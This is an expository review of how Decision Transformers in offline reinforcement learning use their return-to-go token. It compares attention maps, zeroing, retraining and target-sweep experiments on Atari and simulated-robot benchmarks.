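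However, competition alone can't stop a useful token from getting attention. If 58 other tokens match the query equally well, the current RTG's query-key product needs to be only about 4 higher than theirs for it to take half of the attention. Training will raise that product if doing so lowers the loss enough. Low attention may therefore result from the RTG's redundancy rather than from competition, and the map would look the same in both cases.

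Tanaka and colleagues offer a second explanation. On some datasets, including the one used for their attention maps, their DT collected nearly the same return whatever the target, which they attribute to overfitting in the range of returns where most of the data lie. Overfitting could have this effect even if the model gave the target enough attention.

One of their experiments bears directly on the competition hypothesis. As a step towards a redesigned model, they gave the RTGs a separate attention operation, so that states and actions could not draw attention away from them. This alone reduced the average gap between target and actual return by 26% on Ant, 15% on HalfCheetah, 13% on Walker and 1% on Hopper, all with Medium-Replay data. The gap shrank much more only when they also changed how the network merged the result with the other tokens. So competition may be part of the problem,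 but on Hopper the agent followed its target hardly any better even though the RTGs received all of the attention in that operation.

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* gives the opposite explanation, that superfluous RTGs interfere with attention to the states. Both could be true, since old RTGs might draw attention away from the states while the current RTG gets too little. But the same paper includes a DT that masks out every RTG except the latest. Its scores were between 0.7 points lower and 1.5 points higher than the ordinary DT's on the nine datasets, whereas the redesigned model gained up to 31.1 points. Removing the old RTGs therefore explains little of the improvement in scores. These scores don't measure whether removing them improves the response to a changed target.

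### From low attention to low influence

Suppose that the current RTG gets a score of $\alpha$ in the first layer and has the value vector $v$, and that the other tokens together contribute an average value vector $u$. The layer's output at the current state is then $\alpha v + (1-\alpha)u$. If the user changes this RTG and nothing else, its score becomes $\alpha'$ and its value vector $v'$, and the output changes by

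$$\Delta z = \alpha'(v' - u) - \alpha(v - u)$$

The map shows only $\alpha$, not the value vectors or the score at the new target.

The length of a token's value vector can greatly affect how much the token contributes to a head's output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these lengths in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They multiplied each attention score by the length of the token's value vector, after transforming the vector with the matrix that the layer applies after attention. In the head where these lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very high attention to the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker contributed little because its vectors were so short. They interpret this as a way for a head to do nothing,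 since its scores must sum to one even when no token has useful information.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports the opposite mismatch, in which tokens get little attention but have very long value vectors. An RTG could be such a token. DTs normalise the vectors entering each attention layer, which removes differences in their length, but the value matrix can still stretch some directions much more than others. None of the three DT maps shows the lengths of the value vectors.

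A target return may also need very little attention because it is a single number, which the network can encode along one direction in a 128-component vector. If later layers give that direction a large weight, a small contribution can decide the action. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* similarly argues that a single reward or RTG carries too little information to justify a separate token. Only the latest RTG is theoretically necessary, so a DT could use it perfectly and still give almost no attention to the other 19 or 29 in its window.

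Later layers also limit what attention maps can show. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at each position, through what is called the residual path. This preserves the RTG's information at its own position, where the second or third layer can still use it, but it also makes later maps harder to interpret. In the first layer, a state's position contains only the state and its timestep, so attention to that position is attention to the state. By the second layer, the same position may also contain information about an earlier RTG, so attention that appears to go to a state may be carrying information about the target return.

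Attention patterns can differ between layers and heads. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) examined a Decision Transformer (DT) for a video game. A state in which the agent fired influenced many later tokens in one head of the first layer and one head of the second. While the agent was rounding a corner, several heads in the sixth layer focused on actions instead.

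Averaging can also hide brief bursts of attention. If an RTG gets half of the attention in 10 decisive steps of a 1,000-step episode and 1% in the rest, its average is about 1.5%. In Key-to-Door, one burst at the key would be enough for the RTG to affect the outcome.

### DTs that hardly need attention

An attention map is informative only if the network depends on its attention layers. Lawson and Qureshi (2023), in *Merging Decision Transformers*, trained DTs on expert data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, then copied attention parameters from one robot's model into another's. Replacing them in a single layer reduced performance little or not at all on average. When they replaced the attention parameters in all three layers, the HalfCheetah and Walker models could exchange them with no loss, but exchanges with Hopper worked less well. Kim and colleagues cite this result as showing almost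 no drop in performance, which is too strong for Hopper.

The swap might have worked because all three models had learned similar attention, or because attention hardly mattered. To find out, Lawson and Qureshi removed the attention operation from trained DTs, so that everything passed along the residual path. The table gives the scores before and after, where 100 is the expert's score.

| Training data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
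|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40.4 → 40.8 | 76.4 → 52.2 | 75.3 → 74.3 |
| Expert | 89.9 → 90.1 | 108.8 → 68.8 | 109.4 → 109.8 |
| Medium-Expert | 88.6 → 41.5 | 108.3 → 74.1 | 109.4 → 86.9 |

Without attention, no information moves between positions, so the DT has to predict the action from the current state and timestep, without the RTG or the earlier history. Removing attention made almost no difference to the score on the single-policy data for HalfCheetah and Walker. Even if a map of one of those models showed high attention to the RTGs, the model's score would barely depend on it.

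On the mixed Medium-Expert data, by contrast, removing attention lowered HalfCheetah's score to 41.5, close to that of the DT trained only on Medium data. Attention had apparently supplied the information that made the model act like the expert rather than the weaker policy. That information could have come from the RTGs, the history or both, and removing attention cuts off both at once. Some scores may also have fallen because the later parts of the network had never received such inputs in training, which could explain why Hopper did worse even on single-policy data.

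### What a map can establish

Researchers who study language models had already argued about how well attention scores explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the scores correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is left out. They also replaced the scores in trained models with very different ones and often got nearly the same output. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that replacing the scores this way treats each one as independent of the parameters that compute it. If a trained model would never produce the substitute scores, they are poor evidence about the scores it does produce.

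Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection supports reading a Decision Transformer's attention map as a description of how that particular network collects information. Tanaka and colleagues can therefore fairly say that their model drew mostly on states in the first layer. But the objection doesn't show that a low attention score measures a token's influence.

A fuller set of attention maps could come closer to showing that the model ignores the RTG. The current RTG comes just before the current state, so the causal mask lets only the current state's position attend to it. If the attention scores from that position to the RTG were tiny in every layer and head, at every target return and step, and the value vectors were of ordinary length, the current RTG would probably have little effect. But older RTGs could still carry the target return.

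Leaving the token out, as Jain and Wallace did with words, measures its effect more directly. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on Hopper's Medium data, which they had also used for their attention map. Attention dipped at the RTGs in the map, yet setting the RTGs to zero lowered the DT's score about as much as setting the actions to zero.

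## What happens when the token is removed, zeroed or changed?

To measure how much a Decision Transformer (DT) depends on its return-to-go (RTG), researchers can set the RTGs to zero in a trained model, train a new model without RTGs, or give the trained model a different target return, and then observe how the agent behaves. These tests measure different things, and their results can conflict even on the same dataset.

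### Setting the RTGs to zero

Kim and colleagues ran their zeroing test on a DT and on their own Decision ConvFormer, both trained on the Medium data for Hopper, the one-legged robot. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution. In each layer, every position receives a weighted sum of the latest six tokens, with weights that are the same for every input. While the models controlled the robot, Kim and colleagues zeroed all the RTGs, all the actions, or all the states except the current one.

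The DT lost a little of its score each time, slightly more for the states than for the other inputs. The convolutional model lost nothing without the actions, but it lost over 40% without the RTGs or the earlier states. Kim and colleagues concluded that their model had learned which inputs matter and that the DT apparently had not.

However, setting the RTG to zero both removes information and sets the target for further reward to zero. A model that followed its RTG perfectly would score close to zero in this test, so the convolutional model's score may have dropped sharply partly because it followed the target. The DT performed almost as well as before, which is evidence that it responds weakly to a zero RTG but doesn't show that the RTG was useless to it at ordinary values.

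A constant RTG of zero is also unlike anything in training. In a recording, the RTG drops a little at every step as the robot earns rewards, and it gets close to zero only in the last few steps, which for Hopper are often the moments before it falls over. A window with 20 identical zeros never occurs in the middle of a normal run, so the model's response depends on how it extrapolates. A zero action, by contrast, is zero torque, which lies in the middle of the normal range. Zeroing the RTGs is therefore a more drastic change than zeroing the actions, so the two losses are hard to compare.

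The effect of zeroing a token can depend on how the programmer encoded it, even when the encodings carry the same information. In the earlier example of a good and a bad policy, the best prediction gives "right" a probability of 0.86 on the first move under a "high" tag and 0.14 under a "low" tag. If "high" is encoded as 1 and "low" as 0, zeroing a "high" tag turns it into a "low" tag, and the probability drops to 0.14. If the codes are 1 and −1, a simple logistic model would predict 0.5, because zero lies halfway between them.

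Replacing the returns-to-go (RTGs) with those from another recording at the same timesteps keeps the values realistic, and the researcher can average over many replacements. The new RTGs may still conflict with the history, though, and the training data contain few examples of what the model should do when they do.

Zeroing one input at a time can also miss the model's dependence on information that two inputs share. If the RTGs and the history both indicate which policy to follow, the model may still work with one of them missing, but not both. Removing attention cuts off both the RTGs and the earlier history, and it reduced the performance of Lawson and Qureshi's DT far more on this dataset. That test has its own problems, but its result is a reason not to conclude from small losses in separate tests that none of the inputs matters.

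### Training a new model without RTGs

Retraining a network without RTGs shows how much they help it learn from a given dataset. In the cleanest comparison, from the original DT paper, Chen and colleagues trained the same network on Atari games with the same settings but without RTGs. The data were 1% of a game-playing agent's experience while it was learning, so they covered many levels of skill. Kim and colleagues later repeated the comparison using the official DT code, with twice as many passes through the data and four extra games. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is that of a professional player.

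| Game | Chen and colleagues: with RTGs | Without | Kim and colleagues: with RTGs | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 242.4 | 142.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 20.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 105.6 | 76.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Asterix | | | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Frostbite | | | 25.6 | 16.1 |
| Assault | | | 52.1 | 62.1 |
| Gopher | | | 34.8 | 33.8 |

Chen and colleagues trained only three models of each kind, and their Breakout scores varied so much that the gap could have been luck. The repeat found a similar gap, which makes luck less likely. Across the eight games, the average score fell from 62.2 to 44.9 without RTGs, and Breakout alone accounts for 72% of the drop. Removing the RTGs hardly mattered in Seaquest, Asterix and Gopher. In Assault the model did better without them, although its scores with RTGs varied widely between runs.

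The comparisons for simulated robots isolate the effect of the RTGs less well. The behaviour-cloning model that did so much worse than DT on Hopper's Medium-Replay data was an ordinary feedforward network that received only the current state and trained for a quarter as many steps, so the gap reflects more than the missing RTGs. Chen and colleagues also tried a transformer for behaviour cloning but found the simpler network did better.

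The apparent value of the RTG also depends on which data the comparison model is trained on. On HalfCheetah's Medium-Replay data, DT scored 36.6 and behaviour cloning 4.3, which suggests that the RTG adds about 32 points. But when Chen and colleagues trained the cloning model on only the 40% of the data with the highest returns, it scored 41.1. Selecting recordings by return uses much the same information as the RTG, but before training rather than during it. The token may therefore help a model trained on all the data but be unnecessary when the training data contains only good examples.

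### What a retrained model can say about the original

If a DT ignored its RTGs completely, it would choose its actions from the history alone, and a network trained without RTGs could have learned to do the same. A large performance gap between the two, like the one in Breakout, is therefore evidence that the DT used its RTGs in some way.

The information a model uses from RTG tokens may not be the target return, because consecutive RTGs also record past rewards. Tanaka and colleagues tested a related transformer, StARformer, which normally receives past rewards and no target. They replaced the rewards with RTGs so that they could set a target, and cite the StARformer designers' finding that this change has little effect on performance. So a model can score about as well with a record of past rewards as with a target.

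Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in the Hopper recordings to the last step and trained new Decision Transformers (DTs) on the modified data. Because no reward arrives before the end, the return-to-go (RTG) stays at the episode's total return throughout, much like a tag at the front of a text, and contains no record of rewards along the way.

| Hopper data | Ordinary rewards | All reward at the last step |
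|---|---|---|
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 |
| Medium-Replay | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| Medium-Expert | 107.6 | 107.3 |

The Decision Transformer lost at most 7 points on Hopper, so most of its performance there doesn't depend on inferring past rewards from the returns-to-go (RTGs) or tracking how much of the target return remains. Atari may differ, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison on Breakout, where the RTGs helped most.

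An unchanged score after retraining without RTGs is harder to interpret. The new network may have learned to get from the history the information that the original network got from its RTGs. In that case the RTGs are replaceable, but the original network might still fail if they were removed.

Zeroing action tokens in a trained model and retraining without them can have opposite effects. Zeroing them slightly lowered the DT's score on Hopper's Medium data, but when Kim and colleagues trained DTs without action tokens on Hopper's Medium-Replay data, the score rose from 82.2 to 85.6. The datasets differ, so this isn't a strict comparison. Still, a trained model can plausibly depend on an input even if training without it would have led to a higher score.

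### A small gridworld where the token is essential

In Key-to-Door, the three-room grid environment, Chen and colleagues trained the models only on recordings of random actions. With 10,000 recordings, DT reached the door with the key in 94.6% of episodes when they conditioned it on success, compared with 1.6% for behaviour cloning and 3.1% for random actions. With 1,000 recordings, DT succeeded in 71.8% of episodes and behaviour cloning in 1.4%.

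The token matters so much here because the history is a poor substitute for it. One random policy produced every recording, so earlier moves can't be used to identify a skilled player. In the first room, the history doesn't show whether the agent is about to pick up the key. A high RTG indicates that it will, because only agents that picked up the key were later rewarded. The same kind of network can therefore depend almost entirely on its token when the token helps predict actions that the history doesn't.

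Cloning only the successful recordings worked as well as the DT, reaching 95.1% with 10,000 recordings. This again shows that information about returns was essential, though not that it had to be supplied as a token.

### Changing the target

A user of a trained model mostly wants to know whether asking for a different return produces one. Researchers test this with a target sweep, in which they run the model at many target returns and compare the actual returns. A sweep leaves no inputs missing, and the model should be able to meet the requested targets, at least within the range of the data.

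In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues varied the target return for four Atari games and for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker with Medium-Replay data. They reported a high correlation between target and actual return on every task and an almost perfect match on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, the agent could exceed the best return in its dataset when given a higher target.

Later sweeps gave less favourable results. Tanaka and colleagues tested four robots at seven targets that depended on the returns in each dataset, with 100 episodes per target for each of three trained models. Yang and Zhang gave each robot a fixed range of targets, whatever the dataset, and tested every 100 points with 30 episodes per target. For HalfCheetah, the range was −280 to 12,135. Both groups used the official DT code.

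The table compares their errors for DT. Tanaka and colleagues use the average absolute difference, on a scale set by their lowest and highest targets. Yang and Zhang use the square root of the average squared difference, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

| Robot and data | Tanaka and colleagues | Yang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Medium-Replay | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| HalfCheetah, Medium | 36.9 | 29.2 |
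| HalfCheetah, Medium-Expert | 17.0 | 19.8 |
| Hopper, Medium-Replay | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, Medium | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Hopper, Medium-Expert | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Walker, Medium-Replay | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| Walker, Medium | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| Walker, Medium-Expert | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Ant, Medium-Replay | 23.2 | |
| Ant, Medium | 37.3 | |
| Ant, Medium-Expert | 22.0 | |
| Lowest possible error if the policy ignores the target | 28.6 | 28.9 |

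The last row gives the errors of a policy that always collects 50, the best a policy can do if it ignores its target. Any error clearly below these values means the return changed with the target.

By this standard, the DT rarely ignored its target completely. Its error was below the limit in ten of the twelve tests by Tanaka and colleagues and six of the nine by Yang and Zhang. The exceptions were mostly on the single-policy Medium datasets.

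The limit also qualifies the result for Ant with Medium-Replay data. Tanaka and colleagues describe the DT's return there as constant, but a truly constant return can't produce an error of 23.2, so the agent must have responded somewhat, though far too little to be useful.

An error below the limit doesn't establish fine control either. On HalfCheetah's Medium-Expert data, the weaker policy scores about 42 and the expert about 90. A model that followed the weaker policy for targets up to 66 and the expert for higher ones would have an error of about 18.5 in Yang and Zhang's sweep. The DT's error was 19.8, so it may have done little more than choose between the two policies.

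Another experiment by Yang and Zhang fits this explanation. They tried to use the RTG to make models trained on the same Medium-Expert data run HalfCheetah at a set speed between 0 and 3. To be fair to each model, they first tried 40 RTGs at each end of the speed range and interpolated between the best ones. The DT lost an average of 765 points over 200 steps, or 3.8 per step, nearly all of it for running at the wrong speed. The weaker policy in the data earns about 5 points per step, mostly for forward speed, so a robot that always ran at that policy's pace would lose roughly as much as the DT did. The DT apparently couldn't run slower than either policy in its data. A model that Yang and Zhang trained with an additional objective lost 142 points.

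### The conflict over HalfCheetah

The sweeps differ most on HalfCheetah with Medium-Replay data. Chen and colleagues reported an almost perfect match, and the error of 7.2 from Tanaka and colleagues supports this. Yang and Zhang reported almost no response on HalfCheetah, and their error of 30.9 on this dataset is above the limit.

Much of this comes from the choice of targets. The recordings contain little expert behaviour, and the best DT score that Yang and Zhang list for this dataset is 36.6. Their targets are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, so almost two-thirds of them are above that score. Tanaka and colleagues chose targets within the range of the data.

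In the sweep by Yang and Zhang, a DT that matched every target up to 36.6 and scored 36.6 on all higher targets would have an error of 29.1. A DT that scored 36.6 whatever the target would have an error of 31.8. The actual error was 30.9. Since following the target perfectly up to 36.6 would lower the error by less than three points, the error on this dataset mostly reflects the highest score the agent can reach.

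The calculation doesn't fully explain Yang and Zhang's results, because they also plotted the actual returns and saw almost no change. That seems hard to reconcile with an almost perfect match in the lower third of the range. Slightly different training runs may have produced models that respond differently, which could happen if the RTG reduces the training loss only a little. Testing one trained model on both sets of targets would help check this. Until someone does that, it is fair to conclude that a DT can follow its target on this dataset within the range of the data but has little control above it.

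The results don't conflict in this way for HalfCheetah's Medium data, because both later groups found errors above the limit and Chen and colleagues didn't include that dataset in their sweep.

The results also differ on Pong, and the range of targets doesn't obviously explain the difference. Chen and colleagues reported a near-perfect match, while Tanaka and colleagues found an average error of 20.4, compared with 21.8 on Breakout and 42.5 on Seaquest. On Qbert the error was 184, which is possible only if the agent's returns were often far outside the range of the targets. The Qbert error also varied greatly between trained models.

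### When zeroing and changing the target disagree

The effects of zeroing the RTGs and changing the target can be compared directly on the Hopper Medium dataset. When Kim and colleagues zeroed the RTGs, their convolutional model lost over 40% of its score and the DT lost very little. But when Yang and Zhang varied the target, the two models followed it almost equally well, with errors of 16.0 for the convolutional model and 16.1 for the DT. Both errors are well below the limit of 28.9, so the DT's return did change with its target.

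This may be because the RTG stays at zero in the zeroing test, whereas in a sweep with a target of zero, the program subtracts each reward, so the RTG soon becomes negative and keeps falling. The two groups also trained their models separately. Whatever the reason, a small loss after zeroing did not mean that the DT ignored its target on Hopper.

A sweep can also measure how behaviour changes, instead of returns. Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, trained a DT to control simulated traffic lights so that emergency vehicles get through quickly. As they lowered the target return from 100 to −400 in seven steps, the emergency vehicle's travel time rose smoothly from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds, while the average delay for other vehicles fell from 16.8 to 5.4 seconds. A dispatcher could use such a token to balance emergency travel time against delays to other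 traffic. These figures show that the token changes behaviour, but not that the system achieves the requested return, because travel times and delays are not returns.

### How reported scores hide the response

For their main comparison, Kim and colleagues tried six target returns per model, up to 20 times the usual target on the simulated robots, and reported the highest score. A model that scores 70 at all six targets therefore gets the same entry as one that scores 70 at one target and 20 at the rest. Picking the highest score also tends to overstate performance through chance. If the true score were the same at all six targets and the measurements varied independently, the reported score would be about 1.3 standard deviations too high on average.

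On the Walker robot with Medium-Expert data, two models with similar best scores differed greatly in how closely they matched the target. Yang and Zhang list a best score of 108.1 for DT and 112.6 for QT, one of the variants with a Q-function. In their sweep of targets, however, DT had an error of 18.9 and QT had an error of 63.7. A policy that scored 107 whatever the target would have about the same error as QT.

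Sweeps can also mislead if they cover only high targets. Kim and colleagues raised the target on Hopper's Medium data far beyond the usual value and found that their model's score held up much better than the DT's. They took this as a sign that the model understands how to reach higher returns than it has seen. But a model that ignores its target would also keep a level score as the target rises. In this case, the zeroing test shows that the model does not ignore its target completely. Together, the two results suggest that the model responds to low RTGs and that its response levels off at high ones.

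Chen and colleagues, like Yang and Zhang, compare the target with the average return, which also hides variation between episodes. An agent that falls over immediately in half of its episodes and plays perfectly in the other half would average near 50, so it would appear to follow a target of 50. It would be useless to a game developer who wants a mediocre opponent.

| Intervention | Finding | What one may conclude |
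|---|---|---|
| Zero the RTGs in a trained model | On Hopper Medium, the DT lost little and the convolutional model over 40% | How strongly that model reacts to a constant zero, but not how it uses ordinary RTGs |
| Train the same network without RTGs | The average over eight Atari games fell from 62.2 to 44.9, mostly because of Breakout | RTGs can help a network learn from these data, though not necessarily as a target |
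| Move all reward to the last step and retrain | Hopper scores fell by 0.3 to 6.9 points | On Hopper, the record of past rewards in the RTGs adds little to the score |
| Train on random actions with and without returns | On Key-to-Door, 94.6% success for DT and 1.6% for behaviour cloning | Information about returns is essential when the history can't replace it |
| Vary the target within the range of the data | DT's error was too low for a policy that ignores its target in 10 of 12 robot tests | The actual return usually depends on the target, but often only partly |
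| Vary the target over a fixed, wider range | DT showed almost no response on HalfCheetah, but its error was too low for a policy that ignores its target in 6 of 9 tests | The model has little control beyond its data, which says little about control within them |
| Report the best score over several targets | On Walker Medium-Expert, DT and QT scored 108.1 and 112.6, with errors of 18.9 and 63.7 in a sweep | How well the agent can perform, but not whether it responds to its target |

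## Does the model really infer the behaviour policy from history?

If a Decision Transformer (DT) hardly responds to its return-to-go (RTG), something else must be determining its actions. One candidate is the behaviour policy, inferred from the history. In the original DT paper, Chen and colleagues found that DT plays Atari games better with a longer window. They hypothesised that when the data come from many policies, the earlier steps let the model "identify which policy generated the actions", but they didn't test this directly. Alternatively, the current state might be enough to predict the action, or the network might lose the return signal even where it would be useful.

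### Three explanations and what each predicts

In the earlier example of a good and a bad policy, two or three moves were enough to outweigh the tag. With continuous actions, even one may be enough. Suppose two policies control a robot with six joints, and their average torques at each joint differ by one standard deviation of the random variation. One action then raises the log odds of the true policy by 3 on average, and an increase of 3 turns even odds into about 20 to 1.

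The model might need only the current state, with no memory of earlier steps. Different policies may act alike in a given state, or they may reach different states. A robot that is already running fast is probably controlled by a policy that can run fast, so its current state can be enough to identify the policy.

The network could also fail to use an informative RTG, for example because other tokens draw attention away from it. A low prediction loss doesn't rule this out. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict a simulated robot arm's actions from its state and a goal. Networks with different widths and amounts of dropout had nearly identical losses on held-out data, but their scores differed by up to a factor of 1.4. Architecture seems to affect how much a network relies on RTGs too, since Kim and colleagues' convolutional model lost far more of its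 score than a DT trained on the same Hopper data when they zeroed the RTGs.

The table shows how strongly a model should respond to its RTG in each case.

| Explanation | Data from one policy | Data from many policies | Longer window | First step of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier steps reveal the policy | There is no policy to identify, so a weak response needs another cause | Weak once the history identifies the policy | Weaker | Stronger than later |
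| The current state nearly fixes the action | Weak | Weak if the policies act alike or visit different states | No change | Stronger only if the policies start in similar states and act differently there |
| The network loses the return signal | Weaker than the data justify | Weaker than the data justify | Weaker if tokens compete for attention | Stronger if tokens compete, otherwise as weak as later |

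Policy inference and competition for attention predict the same effects of window length and of the first step. A short window contains little evidence about the policy, but also few tokens to compete with the RTG. The type of data better distinguishes the two explanations, because competition can occur even when only one policy produced the recordings.

### Weak responses with no policy to infer

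Each D4RL Medium dataset comes from a single policy, so a DT trained on one can't learn to tell policies apart. Kim and colleagues' attention map, in which RTGs have low scores, came from Hopper's Medium data. So did the test in which zeroing the RTGs only slightly reduced the DT's performance. Neither result can therefore show that the DT inferred a policy from the history.

The two clearest failures in the sweeps by Tanaka and colleagues, on HalfCheetah and Ant, also occurred on Medium data. The DT's average error over four robots was 28.5 on Medium data and 12.7 on the mixed Medium-Replay data. If policy inference were the main cause of weak responses, the mixed data should give the worse results.

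This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Tanaka and colleagues scaled the errors to the range of returns in each dataset. The same absolute error becomes a larger scaled error when that range is narrower.

A sweep can also miss policy inference because the agent's own actions become its history. Suppose a user asks for a low return and the DT uses the RTG to choose its first few actions, which are poor. The history then looks like a weak policy's, and the DT can go on playing badly without using the RTG again. The actual return would follow the target even though the model ignored the RTG for most of the episode. A researcher would have to change the target partway through to detect this.

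### Do longer windows help because they reveal the policy?

Chen and colleagues based their hypothesis on a test with the Atari data, which mix many policies. They gave the DT only the current timestep. The next table compares its scores with those of the full DT and of the same network trained without RTGs.

| Game | RTG and history | History without RTG | RTG with the current step only |
|---|---|---|---|
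| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

In all four games, the DT scored lower without the earlier steps than without the RTG, although its scores on Qbert varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. Each state already contained four successive frames, so the DT didn't need the earlier steps to infer which way the ball was moving.

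Earlier steps could also help without revealing the behaviour policy. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* treats the history as a source for the belief state, an estimate of the parts of the environment that the agent can't observe directly. That estimate helps the agent choose a good action regardless of which policy produced the trajectory.

A longer window also gives a DT more to learn from during training. The model predicts an action at every step in its window, so each training example provides 30 predictions with a 30-step window but only one with a single-step window. Chen and colleagues allowed for this effect when they wrote that context might improve "the training dynamics". Their Pong results are consistent with it. A network that cloned only the best tenth of the recordings also scored 2.5, so a score that low can come from having too little to learn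 from.

Kim and colleagues' results for their convolutional model, Decision ConvFormer, allow a cleaner check. In one version, each of the three layers combined only the latest three tokens at each position, so the predicted action could depend on at most the latest seven tokens, whether the window was 8 or 20 steps long. Yet the score on Hopper's Medium data was 83.5 with the shorter window and 90.1 with the longer one. With filters that covered six tokens, the score went from 92.5 to 94.2, though the predicted action still couldn't depend on the additional steps. The longer windows can't have helped by giving the model more history. Some of the difference may be chance, since Kim and colleagues don't report how much these scores varied between runs, but any remainder must come from training.

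Window length matters much less for Decision Transformers on simulated robots than on Atari. Kim and colleagues tried three lengths and averaged the scores over the Medium and Medium-Replay data.

| Robot | 20 steps | 8 steps | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 77.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Walker | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 39.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 |

Shortening the history didn't improve these scores, which suggests that a long history doesn't generally hurt a DT's performance. The scores are weaker evidence about policy inference, because they average over data from one policy and data from many, so they don't show where performance dropped. Even a two-step window also includes one earlier state and action, which may be enough to identify a policy.

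### A network with no history

Emmons and colleagues removed all earlier steps from the input. Their RvS network has two hidden layers and receives only the current state and a target for the average future reward. They compared it with DT and with their own carefully tuned behaviour cloning, which receives only the state. The scores are averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

| Data | State only | State and return (RvS) | State, return and history (DT) |
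|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 56.9 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| Medium-Replay | 26.9 | 57.4 | 62.0 |
| Medium-Expert | 71.7 | 100.0 | 100.8 |

RvS came within five points of DT on every type of data. If DT needed the history to tell policies apart, its lead should have been largest on the mixed datasets. It led by 4.6 points on Medium-Replay, but also by 3.6 on the single-policy data, and by only 0.8 on Medium-Expert, which mixes two policies of very different skill.

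The comparison shows that a network can score well from the state and return alone. A DT that also receives the history could still rely on it instead of the return. Measuring how well the history can replace the return on these robots would require a well-tuned transformer that receives the history but not the return.

The HalfCheetah results best support the view that the current state is enough. On the Medium-Replay data, the tuned cloning network scored 36.6, the same as DT, while the cloning network used by Chen and colleagues had scored only 4.3. Kim and colleagues also ran DT without attention on HalfCheetah, so it couldn't use the RTG or the earlier steps. This version averaged 39.5 over the Medium and Medium-Replay data, compared with 39.8 for the ordinary DT.

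Still, the state doesn't fully determine HalfCheetah's actions. Tanaka and colleagues found that a DT trained on the Medium-Replay data closely followed targets within the data's range, so the RTG must have affected some of its actions. The current state may be enough to reach the usual top score but not to choose a lower one. On Hopper and Walker, the state wasn't enough to reach even a high score. Cloning scored 18.1 and 26.0 on their Medium-Replay data, while RvS scored 73.5 and 60.6.

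RvS also failed to give fine control. When Emmons and colleagues trained it on Walker's Medium-Expert data, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Returns clustered around those of the two policies in the data, with none in between. A DT trained on HalfCheetah's Medium-Expert data may have switched between two policies in the same way. RvS never receives earlier steps, so inferring the policy from them can't have caused its problem.

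### Forgetting a bad start

If a weak history makes a model continue to play weakly, hiding that history should help. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) presents a model designed to do this. The paper gives the example of two recordings that pass through the same state, one leading to a good result and the other to a bad one. An agent that arrives by the bad route tends to stay on it if the model receives the previous state, but can switch to the better ending if the model receives only the shared state. Researchers call this stitching because it joins parts of different recordings.

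The Elastic Decision Transformer (EDT) chooses a new window length before every action. It tries lengths of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and for each one estimates the highest return that followed such a history in the data. It learns this estimate with a squared error that penalises guesses that are too low 99 times more heavily than those that are too high. Suppose the good ending earns 10, the bad one earns 2, and both are equally common. The estimate would be 9.92 from the shared state alone and 2 if the window included the bad route, so on the bad route the EDT would drop the earlier steps. On the good route it would not need to shorten the window, since the longer history gives an estimate of 10.

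The EDT also sets its own target return, so the user doesn't supply one. It predicts a distribution of possible returns and shifts it towards high values.

Wu and colleagues compared this flexible window with fixed windows in the same model. The results below are averages of their scores across Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant.

| Window | Medium | Medium-Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 steps | 64.6 | 56.4 |
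| Always 20 steps | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| Elastic | 69.2 | 73.4 |

The elastic window scored 12.0 points higher than the 20-step window on mixed data and 3.7 points higher on data from one policy. We would expect the larger gain on mixed data if a weak history makes the model imitate a weak policy. The five-step window did worse than the 20-step window, which suggests that the benefit comes from discarding history selectively.

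Other details fit policy inference less well. The EDT used short windows more often on the Medium data, where it had no better policy to switch to. Wu and colleagues explain that recordings from one policy often pass through similar states, while different policies visit different states and so offer fewer places to switch. But if different policies visit different states, a model that had discarded every earlier step could often still recognise a weak policy from the current state.

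The gain might also come from better targets, because changing the window changes the return the EDT predicts and therefore its target return. The scores also varied a lot. On Hopper's Medium-Replay data, the 20-step version averaged 67.6 with a spread of 27.7 across five training runs.

EDT's advantage over an ordinary DT is smaller than Wu and colleagues' results suggest. On the Medium-Replay data, they report 89.0 for EDT and 61.9 for DT on Hopper, and 74.8 and 43.3 on Walker. Chen and colleagues had reported higher DT scores on the same data, 82.7 on Hopper and 66.6 on Walker, and Kim and colleagues, who picked the best of six targets, got 85.6 and 71.2. EDT beats these DT scores by 3 to 9 points, instead of about 30.

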